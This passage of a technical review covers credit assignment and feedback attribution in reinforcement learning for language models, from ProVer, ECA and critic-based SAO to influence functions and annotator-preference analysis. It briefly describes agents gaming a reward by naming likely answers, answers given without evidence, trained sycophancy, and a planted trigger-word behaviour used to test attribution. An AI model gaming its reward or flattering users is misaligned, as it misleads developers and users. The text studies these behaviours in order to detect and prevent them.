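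If three continuations succeed from before the segment and six from after it, the difference in success rate is 0.375. In a group with two successes, the usual credit, without dividing by the standard deviation, is 0.75. Adding the difference gives the tokens the agent wrote in that segment a credit of 1.125. If the difference is zero or negative, the credit stays at 0.75.

Jung and colleagues report that average success rose from 54.1% with GRPO to 59.4% with their method for Qwen3.5-2B, a relative gain of 9.91%, and from 60.1% to 64.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, a relative gain of 7.12%. The error margins come from repeated evaluations, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

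In control experiments, giving GRPO a similar number of extra trajectories did not raise its average score. With the 4-billion-parameter model, testing randomly chosen segments averaged 59.7%, about the same as GRPO. Restarting mathematics solutions from random points also did no better than GRPO, so in both settings the benefit depends on choosing the segments or restart points well.

The judge does not need to be especially strong. The default, GPT-5.4 mini, gave better results than the larger GPT-5.4, which averaged 62.4%. Using a judge's verdicts directly as credit, as the earlier method CriticSearch does, averaged 62.3%. ProVer generated 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter model, but on search questions each update took 2.25 minutes, compared with 1.39 for GRPO.

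Keeping only positive results introduces a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a segment has no effect, so the agent succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after the segment. With eight continuations from each point, chance alone gives the segment an average bonus of about 0.1. ProVer also leaves useful steps in failed trajectories with their original negative credit.

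### When every attempt fails

If no attempt succeeds, these methods have nothing to compare. For questions that require searching, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, use the correct answer to judge whether each search found useful documents. Their method, ECA, shows a frozen copy of the policy the question $x$ and the documents $D$ found so far, and measures how probable the reference answer $y^*$ is:

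$$\Phi(D)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log\pi(y^*_\ell\mid x,D,y^*_{<\ell})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The copy's input excludes the agent's reasoning and queries, because the agent could otherwise raise the score by mentioning likely answers in its reasoning without finding any evidence.

A search's credit depends on the change in this score from just before the search to the end of the attempt. This includes the effects of later searches, because one search can make the next one possible. Suppose the score starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after the second brings back misleading documents, and stays there after the third finds nothing new. The changes are +1 for the first search, −3 for the second and 0 for the third.

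ECA scales these values and compares each with those of the trajectories in the other half of the group. It limits the result to between −0.2 and +0.2 and adds it to the usual advantage of the query and the reasoning that precedes the query. A search that finds no new documents cannot receive a positive bonus. Credit for the final answer depends only on whether the answer is correct.

With the 3-billion-parameter model, this produced a signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every attempt failed. When a version of the same credit was applied to the query but not to the reasoning before it, the trained model did worse than with GRPO, even though 98.0% of such groups still had a signal.

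The full method raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks over GRPO by 1.03 points with the 3-billion-parameter model, from 37.19% to 38.22%, and by 4.80 points with the 7-billion-parameter model, from 37.82% to 42.62%. The larger gain partly reflects a weak baseline, because GRPO scored only slightly higher with the larger model than with the smaller one. RLOO reached 40.56% with the larger model, and the gain over it is about 2 points. The smaller model issued duplicate queries in 24.8% of attempts under the full method, compared with 42.4% under GRPO.

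One limit of ECA is that its agents could search at most three times. ECA can also give too little credit to a search that finds an intermediate fact, because the document containing that fact may not make the final answer more probable.

Rewarding evidence separately also discourages agents from answering from memory. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reports that Search-R1, an agent trained only on outcomes, became more accurate on all seven benchmarks, but on one the share of its correct answers supported by retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. The paper's method separately adjusts the credit for finding evidence and for using it. It raised average accuracy over Search-R1 by 5.7 and 6.3 points on two models, and the supported share from 76.9% to 93.4%.

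Tasks without a reference answer need another source of information. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that each step made progress. In ALFWorld groups where all eight attempts failed, steps that reached a new place or opened or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the tenth that received the most credit. The ranking is plausible, but an agent can handle many objects without getting closer to its goal.

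### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Step credit if every attempt fails? | Parameters, in billions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Recurring states | No | 1.5 to 7 | ALFWorld, WebShop, search |
| GraphGPO | Recurring states | No | 1.5 to 8 | ALFWorld, WebShop |
| MCGPO | Recurring states and progress labels | No | 1.5 to 8 | ALFWorld, WebShop |
| SCPO | A successful attempt and a text-similarity model | No | 1.5 and 7 | ALFWorld, WebShop |
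| ProVer | A judge and restorable states | No | 2 and 4 | ALFWorld, WebShop, search |
| ECA | Reference answers | Yes | 3 and 7 | Search |

The published scores can't be used to rank the methods fairly because the papers differ in their models, test procedures and number of training updates. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained GraphGPO and MCGPO for 250 updates, while Xu and colleagues report 150 for GiGPO and SCPO.

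The environment is a better guide to choosing a method. GiGPO adds almost no overhead where agents revisit identical states. ProVer has the best controls, and it suits simulators and other software whose exact state can be saved and restored. On a live website, where pages change and actions have lasting effects, SCPO is more practical because it doesn't need restarts or exact matches. ECA fits best when the agent rarely succeeds but the correct answers are known.

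## Is comparing a group better than training a critic?

Most of the agent methods above depend on repeated states, restarts, judges or reference answers. A critic needs none of them, because its forecasts of the final reward can give each token its own credit from a single attempt. But training then depends on the quality of those forecasts.

### From forecasts to token credit

PPO first computes a temporal-difference (TD) error for each token, which is the change in the critic's forecast across that token plus any reward that arrives there:

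$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the forecast before token $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward after it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models. With an outcome reward, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, and the forecast after the last token is zero by definition.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds up the TD errors from each token onwards and gives later ones less weight:

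$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$T$ is the position of the last token, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Take the last three passages of the mathematics solution with the sign error as the steps. The chances of success at the start of each were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and the final reward was 1. An exact critic gives these credits:

| Step | λ = 0 (TD error alone) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
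|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Correction | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

With $\lambda=0.5$, the error gets a credit of −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and each step gets the final reward minus the forecast before it. Lower values of $\lambda$ usually make credit less noisy, because it depends less on what happened to come later.

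They also make the critic's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the critic misses the sign error and predicts 0.7 after it. With $\lambda=0$, the error now gets +0.2 and the correction −0.1, so training reinforces the error and discourages the correction. With $\lambda=1$, the error still gets +0.5. The correction gets +0.3 instead of +0.8, but this shift cancels on average, as a baseline does.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, derive the general rule. If the critic's forecast at step $j$ is wrong by $e_j$, the credit at step $t$ changes by

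$$-e_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{j>t}\lambda^{\,j-t-1}e_j$$

The first term acts as a baseline. The second comes from forecasts made after the choice, and it biases the gradient unless $\lambda=1$.

A fixed $\lambda$ works badly for long responses. With $\lambda=0.99$ and a response of 1,000 tokens, the final TD error, which contains the reward, has a weight of only about 0.00004 in the first token's advantage estimate, so that token's credit comes almost entirely from the critic. VAPO, a critic-based method from 2025, sets $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens. This keeps the weight at the first token at about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of length, which is about 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$.

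### Why many developers dropped the critic

According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. The developers cited critics' memory use and unreliable forecasts, and the simplicity of training without one.

The critic is a second large model, so it takes computing time as well as memory. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the extra work as a full forward pass over every response to produce the forecasts and a backward pass to train the critic. The critic has to keep being trained as the policy changes, unlike a reward model, because it forecasts how well the current policy will do. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* avoids the second model by estimating value from the policy's internal states.

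A new critic also forecasts reward poorly at first. The average reward of eight responses needs no training and is a usable baseline from the first update.

### The critic returns in GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but returned to a critic, using PPO, for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team switched because the training tasks ran so long that it divided each attempt into pieces, which made attempts hard to average. GLM-5.3 kept the approach. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes training on single attempts split into compacted segments. Compaction replaces an agent's long history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue within its memory limit.

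Group comparison is still possible when attempts are split into segments, because each attempt has one final reward and all its segments could share the advantage computed from it. But attempts split into different numbers of segments, and later segments start from different histories. The average reward for the original prompt is a poor guide to how well an agent should do from its fifth segment onward, whereas a critic can make a new estimate at that point.

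*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, the method used for GLM-5.2. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating while other responses are still being generated. A group of eight responses can't be used until the slowest one finishes, and by then much of the group's text comes from an older version of the policy. SAO samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes.

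Without a group, SAO depends heavily on its critic, so Hou and colleagues changed how they train it:

- They pretrain the critic on a large set of examples before reinforcement learning begins.
- They update the critic twice for every policy update, so that it keeps up with the policy.
- They freeze its attention layers, which produced most of the unstable gradients, and train its expert layers.
- They skip tool output when computing advantages, linking the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next.

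The last change only partly filters out randomness from the environment, although Hou and colleagues say it does filter it out. The forecast at the start of the next action still reflects what the tool returned. If a server times out and the forecast falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the last token of a good query has a TD error of −0.2. Bai and colleagues also point out in their analysis that the environment's randomness remains in the TD error.

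### What caused SAO's gains?

SAO also changes PPO's clipping rule, which clips a token only in the direction of its credit. SAO discards any token whose probability ratio falls above or below the permitted range, which was 0.7 to 6.0 for mathematics.

The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which could run Python while solving mathematics problems. The scores, in percent, were:

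| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with the new clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

On AIME 2025, the new clipping accounts for 9.3 of the 13.1 points between GRPO and SAO. Much of its benefit comes from preventing training from collapsing. Ordinary GRPO collapsed around update 160, while SAO trained stably for about 1,000 updates. The GRPO score in the table is the last one before the collapse.

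The remaining gap is close to 4 points on all four tests, but the critic isn't the only possible cause. Each batch held 128 responses, from 128 prompts under SAO but only 16 under GRPO, so SAO trained on more varied problems. It also used fresher data.

Hou and colleagues ran a control that helps separate these causes. They kept one response per prompt but replaced the critic with the average of the prompt's eight most recent rewards. This version scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below the untrained model, and 55.3% on BeyondAIME. More prompts are evidently not enough without a good baseline. The control is imperfect, though, because an average of old rewards lags behind an improving policy, while a group's average is current.

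The changes to critic training had uneven effects. With one critic update instead of two, accuracy fell to 95.0% on AIME and 69.8% on BeyondAIME. Training the attention layers lowered AIME accuracy to 90.6% but barely affected BeyondAIME. Computing advantages per token also seems to have helped. After 400 updates, AIME accuracy was 89.8% with this method, compared with 87.3% and 85.8% for two versions that gave every token in a turn the same advantage.

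On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model solved 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO with the new clipping, and 29.8% after SAO. The model solved 14 more problems with SAO than with GRPO, but there was the same difference in the number of prompts.

SAO has a clearer advantage when the model can't make a second attempt. Hou and colleagues simulated a writing service and changed the users' preferred style partway through training. The policy recovered faster and reached higher rewards with a critic than with an average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference.

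### Training without a pretrained critic

Z.ai has not released SAO's pretrained critic, so Bai and colleagues tested a version without it, called LiSAO. LiSAO starts the critic as a copy of the policy with a new output layer and trains it for 10 steps before the first policy update. They compared LiSAO with GRPO on Qwen3-4B over 500 steps. One experiment used ordinary mathematics problems. The other gave the model the same problems and a Python interpreter, and started from a checkpoint already trained to use tools.

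On ordinary mathematics, GRPO led by 9.9 points at step 100 and 11.1 at step 200, but only 1.7 at step 500. With tools, LiSAO trailed by 6.0 points at step 100 and led by 1.4 at the end. The scores are averages over 90 problems from three years of AIME, so both final gaps amount to one or two problems. LiSAO also used SAO's clipping rule, while GRPO used an older one, so LiSAO's small lead with tools may not come from the critic.

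Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to a "cold" critic, one that has not yet learned to forecast. They measured its quality by explained variance:

$$EV=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

This measure is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a critic that does no better than a constant, and negative for one that does worse. When policy updates began at step 10, it was about −3 on mathematics and −5 with tools. It reached zero around step 30 on mathematics and step 36 with tools.

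The timing fits the tool-use results, where LiSAO fell behind immediately. It fits the mathematics results less well, because LiSAO fell behind there only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic has little to distinguish within a written solution when the only reward comes at the end. But the tool-use task also had a single final reward, so this can't be the whole explanation.

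Positive explained variance may also be too weak a test of a critic. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts, but it compares the critic with a single average for the whole batch. A group average is a harder baseline to beat because it already reflects how hard each prompt is. Suppose the model solves half the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. A critic that knows only these success rates has an explained variance of 0.64, although it cannot distinguish a good step from a bad one. The average of the other seven responses in a group of eight reaches 0.59 without any training. A critic with an explained variance of 0.1 or 0.4 would leave much more noise than GRPO does.

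### Starting with groups, then switching

Bai and colleagues' hybrid method, Li2SAO, uses group comparison while the critic learns. It works as follows:

1. Sample eight responses per prompt and train the policy with GRPO's advantages.
2. Train the critic to predict each reward minus its group's average, so that it cannot do well merely by recognising easy prompts.
3. Train the critic only on text after a response has diverged from those with a different outcome, and add a penalty when it ranks a failure too close to or above a success.
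4. Once the critic predicts and ranks outcomes well enough, or after 150 steps, switch to one response per prompt and use GAE.

The switch came at step 142 on mathematics and 137 with tools. Average single-attempt accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | Tools, step 100 | Tools, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
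| Li2SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

The hybrid clearly fixes LiSAO's slow start, but its lead over GRPO is weaker evidence that the critic helps. At step 100 on mathematics, the hybrid was already 7.4 points ahead, although its policy was still learning from GRPO's advantages and the critic had played no part in the updates. That early lead must come from the different clipping or from chance. The final lead, after more than 350 steps with the critic, was only 3.4 points.

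On SWE-Bench Verified, with two 30-billion-parameter models, LiSAO beat GRPO by 0.8 and 0.4 points, and Li2SAO beat it by 2.6 and 1.4. GSPO, which needs no critic, scored slightly higher than LiSAO on both models.

The speed advantage is easier to explain. On mathematics, GRPO took 51.5 hours to run 500 steps with the processors split equally between sampling and training, and 36.4 hours with a better split. LiSAO took 31.8 hours and Li2SAO 28.9, even though both trained a critic. In this asynchronous system, waiting for complete groups took longer than training the critic.

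### More reliable critics

Some failures of critic-based training come from details that can be fixed. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on these problems, so a failure suggests a flaw in the training procedure.

Qi and colleagues found that a standard critic could predict rewards below 0 or above 1, although the true reward always lay between them. Restricting its output to that range stabilised training. With $\lambda<1$, the critic's training target also includes its own earlier predictions, so explained variance can approach 1 while the critic is mostly predicting its own outputs. Training it on the final reward fixed this. They also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. Once the policy solves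 nearly every problem, the advantages are mostly noise from the critic's predictions, and the division magnifies that noise, much as GRPO magnifies tiny differences in a judge's scores.

They then trained the same model on about 40,300 problems. Their critic-based method, BPCO, used one response per prompt and achieved higher training rewards and AIME 2025 scores than Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. This comparison is cleaner than SAO's because both methods used the same clipping rule and the same number of responses per update, but BPCO still used 16 times as many distinct prompts per update.

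Because developers discard the critic after training, it can also see information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer. This doesn't bias the gradient, since the answer is fixed before the policy writes anything. *Le Critique* (2026) found that such a critic explained more of the variation in rewards in every environment tested. The largest improvement in the policy's reward came on Sudoku. On Qi and colleagues' small problem set, giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning, but performance on new problems peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting.

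A method can also combine group comparison with a critic. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) samples several continuations of one unfinished response. If a continuation is still running after 10,000 new tokens, the critic's forecast at that point replaces its final reward in the group comparison. In a test with 16 continuations, averaging these values gave a mean error of 0.065, compared with 0.211 for a single forecast at the starting point. The test favours the average because it measured both estimates against the final rewards of the same 16 continuations. But the method also trained a better policy than ordinary group comparison from the same starting points.

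### Batch size

Wei and colleagues offer the best explanation for the conflicting results. A critic makes the gradient less noisy but can point it in a slightly wrong direction. Larger batches average out noise but cannot correct a wrong direction, so they help GRPO more. The paper approximates how closely the gradient from a batch of $B$ responses aligns with the true one, where 1 is perfect alignment, as

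$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the alignment with an unlimited batch and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose a critic-based method has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 128 responses, the critic-based method scores 0.60 and GRPO 0.34. Their scores are equal at 1,500 responses, and GRPO scores higher with more.

More than 1,200 training runs broadly followed this pattern, although most used small networks on simulated control tasks. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO overtook PPO at 1,024 responses per batch when PPO relied heavily on its critic ($\alpha=0.1$). When PPO relied on its critic only lightly ($\alpha=1.5$), GRPO matched PPO at 256 responses but never overtook it. For agents using a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led at 512 responses and the two tied at 2,048, the largest batch tested, with only one training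 run per setting.

SAO's batches of 128 are in the range where a critic should help, but in theory it helps only if its predictions are accurate enough to reduce noise. LiSAO also used batches of 128 and still did worse than GRPO on mathematics, though its critic had not been pretrained. Wei and colleagues pretrained their mathematics critic and gave it the reference answer and a solution.

They also found that critics justified their extra computation mainly on small budgets. With larger batches, GRPO caught up and needed less estimated compute for the same performance. GRPO therefore remains the sensible default for short problems where large batches are feasible. The case for a critic is strongest when each attempt is long and resource-intensive, provided that developers can pretrain the critic or use group comparison until the critic's predictions are good.

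## Which feedback caused a trained behaviour?

A critic can predict a reward perfectly even if the reward encourages behaviour the developer never wanted, such as praising every business plan that users show the model. Removing that behaviour requires feedback attribution, which traces it to the feedback that caused it.

The ideal test is to remove a piece of feedback, train again and compare the two models. If $f(\theta)$ measures the behaviour, such as the share of bad plans that the model praises, the effect of feedback $z$ is

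$$f(\theta)-f(\theta_{-z})$$

where $\theta$ is the weights after normal training and $\theta_{-z}$ is the weights after training without $z$. Repeating this for each of 100,000 preference labels would take 100,000 training runs. Removing labels one at a time can also miss the cause. If 500 annotators all rewarded flattery, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they produced the habit.

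### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and researchers later applied it to neural networks. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathcal I_f(z_i)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i,\theta^*)$$

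Reading from the right, $\ell(z_i,\theta^*)$ is the loss on example $z_i$ at the trained weights $\theta^*$, and its gradient points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse moves the weights further in directions where the loss is flatter. The gradient of $f$ converts this movement into a change in behaviour. The result, $\mathcal I_f$, is the rate at which $f$ rises as the example gets more weight, so removing one of $n$ examples changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal I_f/n$.

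Suppose a toy model fits a single number to ten ratings by minimising half the squared error. The ratings average 5, and two of them are 9. The Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing one of the 9s lowers the estimate by 0.4. The true drop is 0.44. If both 9s are removed, the formula predicts a drop of 0.8, but the true drop is 1.0. The error grows with the size of the removed set because the formula adds up the individual effects.

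Language models also violate the derivation's assumption that training has reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. The loss of a large network has a more complicated shape, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. The Hessian is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Min and colleagues note that the worst-case error of their approximation grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, and that nobody can measure the actual error on a large model because the exact calculation is infeasible.

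### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find bad labels in the training data of a reward model. They made two versions of a set of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. In one they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response, and in the other they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version. For $f$, they used the loss on a small validation set in which the preferred responses were concise or free of flattery. A label with high influence on that loss pushes the reward model away from those preferences.

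They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen flipped label above a randomly chosen unflipped one. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods and 0.5 for guessing. These figures may understate the method's accuracy, because the original data contained mistakes, and finding one counted as a false alarm.

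The researchers then applied the length test to the original, unflipped labels and had people review the results:

| Labels reviewed | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method is therefore useful for choosing labels to review, but deleting everything it flags would discard many correct labels. It also depends on the validation set. Fifty examples were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when they came from a different dataset. The choice of examples also defines what counts as bias. An annotator who prefers long answers because the details matter looks biased if the validation set contains only short ones.

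This experiment traces the reward model's errors to labels. Tracing the behaviour of a policy trained with that reward model would require a second step.

### When the policy writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, removing an episode changes the policy, and the changed policy then produces different episodes. Influence functions assume a fixed dataset, so they miss this effect. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one training round at a time, during which the data stay fixed. In PPO, they score each record $z_i$ by

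$$I_i=\sum_j\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta_j),\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_j,z_i)\big\rangle$$

where $L$ is the PPO objective for that record, and the sum covers the updates in the round that used it. The product is positive when training on the record moves the weights in a direction that also increases $f$. The target $f$ can be the log-probability of one action, to explain a specific choice, or an estimate of the total reward.

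The most harmful records usually had inaccurate advantages. In Frozen Lake, for example, they included poor moves with positive credit and good moves with negative credit. Some of the problems found by attribution are therefore errors in credit assignment, which a developer would fix by improving the critic, not the feedback.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents after discarding records with negative scores. On standard control and navigation tasks, these agents matched ordinary PPO in 20–67% fewer rounds, while discarding records at random did worse than PPO. They then trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the responses in each round and more than halved the number of rounds needed, so the total running time fell to about a quarter.

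Better training is only indirect evidence about causes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, since they do not estimate what would have happened without a record after further rounds of training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define exactly that quantity. They remove one use of a record, replay the rest of training, including the changed sampling, and compare the final policies. To estimate the result, they follow the small shift in the weights that the removal causes:

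$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)}+B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

Here $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ is the shift after update $j$ of round $t$, and $\Delta_t^{(0)}$ is the shift at the start of the round, when the policy generated its data. The matrix $A$ propagates the existing shift through the next update, and $B$ adds the effect of training on different data. In a simulated lunar landing, some records that looked harmful within one round turned out to help over several.

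Liu and colleagues checked the estimates by removing sets of records, retraining, and comparing the observed effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.19 on one simulated walking task and 0.22 on another. Single-round gradient products scored 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the matrix $B$ made almost no difference, but the test covered only two rounds, so changes in sampling had little time to build up.

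A correlation of 0.2 would be weak evidence that any single record caused a behaviour, but it is still useful for filtering because errors average out over thousands of records. The method needed 42.8% fewer episodes on average than PPO to reach the same performance, and it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast. Related work also focuses on choosing data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores whole responses to filter out those that may reach a correct answer through spurious reasoning, and *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses influence functions to select training data for verifier rewards.

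### Attribution in group-based training

With GRPO, a developer can remove a response from training in two ways. One is to delete it before computing advantages, which changes the advantages of the other responses in the group. If two of eight responses are correct, deleting one of them leaves one correct response among seven and raises its advantage from 1.73 to 2.45. The update then reinforces that similar response more strongly, which may hide the effect of the missing one. The other way is to keep the response's reward in the group statistics and leave only its text out of the update. The two methods can give different results, so anyone reporting the effect of removing a response should specify which one they used.

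*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in GRPO by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first saw ten examples that linked the invented word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO updates, a random half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should pick out the responses that received the bonus.

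In an earlier, similar setup with the bonus available throughout training, Nautiyal had removed those responses and retrained. The share of the 20 test prompts that produced the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses did not change the share, so the bonus strengthened the behaviour.

The attribution methods looked successful at first. Each selected as many responses as had received the bonus, and the share of correct selections was:

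| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The second ranking contains no information about the behaviour, yet it did about as well as the first. GRPO gives updates of similar scale to all groups with mixed rewards, and no update to groups whose responses all receive the same reward. The bonus created mixed groups, so a large gradient was mainly a sign that the model was learning something at that point. Within the early updates that did change the model, every method was close to chance, which was inevitable because the software had stored only one gradient per update, shared by all its responses.

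Nautiyal then computed gradients for individual responses and controlled for fluency, because the trained model also assigned higher probability to responses containing the word. The AUC for gradient similarity was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. Sampling new responses from the second run's model lowered its result from 0.62 to 0.53. An attribution result from one run, or even one batch of samples, can therefore be due to chance. The gradients of the planted word's own tokens pointed towards the behaviour in all three runs, so attribution to tokens may work better than attribution to whole responses.

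This example used a small model and an artificial word, and a text search would have found the responsible responses at once. Behaviours from real training can be much harder to trace. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, which found sycophancy so widespread in a preference dataset that filtering it out would mean discarding much of the data.

### Describing what annotators reward

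When a cause is spread over thousands of labels, a description of the pattern is more useful than a ranking of individual examples. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract such patterns in three steps:

1. Convert the two responses in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data using a few features at a time, then expresses the difference through about four of 32 features.
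2. Show a language model five pairs with high values of a feature and have it describe the difference in words. Keep the description only if a second model, using the description alone, can predict the feature on other pairs.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes the chance that annotators prefer a response, while holding length constant.

The first two steps show what can be measured with a dataset, without using the annotators' choices. For example, if both responses to every request are equally polite, a reward model cannot learn anything about politeness from the labels.

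Movva and colleagues found that the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, which is about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful.

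The features also revealed conflicts between datasets. On LMArena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's dataset, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets may train on contradictory signals.

Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations, so annotators may have reacted to something that accompanies a feature rather than to the feature itself. Changing the labels is a stronger test. Relabelling the harmful LMArena examples that the anti-refusal feature identified raised the safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 37% without lowering overall performance. This comes close to the ideal test, which is to change the feedback and retrain, but it measures the reward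 model and not a policy trained with it.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses annotators' preferences into a short list of written principles, or constitution. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes rules that would explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, tests these, and retains the ones that best predict the annotators' choices. The researchers validate the list by having an AI judge follow it on new comparisons and counting how often the judge agrees with the annotators.

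Agreement is only informative if the judge would not have made the same choices without the principles. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary human preferences, the principles did not improve on the judge's own opinions. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. On 324 unseen comparisons, the judge agreed with 61% of the reversed labels when it followed the extracted principles and with 34% when it did not. The method had clearly detected the reversal, but the principles had lost some of the pattern, since always choosing the opposite of the judge's usual answer would have scored about 66%. Findeis and colleagues also caution that different principles can explain the same preferences. "Prefer detail" and "prefer length" could both explain many of the same choices, and only one of them might be the annotators' reason.

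### Reward models with named criteria

Developers can also make a reward readable from the start by building it from separate scores, as rubric rewards do. Min and colleagues use an example based on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities:

$$r=1.04\,r_{\text{correct}}+0.46\,r_{\text{coherent}}+0.47\,r_{\text{complex}}-0.33\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

If one response scores one point higher on correctness and two points higher on verbosity than another, its reward is 1.04 − 0.66 = 0.38 higher. The developer can see that correctness outweighed the penalty for verbosity. Applying the same breakdown to every response in a group would show which criterion produced most of each response's credit.

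The weights above were tuned against a benchmark, and the evidence for them is that the combined score predicts preferences well. Min and colleagues used them to simulate an expert and gave a second simulated labeller different weights. They then used influence functions to find the second labeller's most helpful and most harmful labels, and adjusting that labeller's weights accordingly raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that both labellers gave every response the same scores on each quality. Real annotators may also disagree about what is correct or coherent, and a list of weights would not show this.

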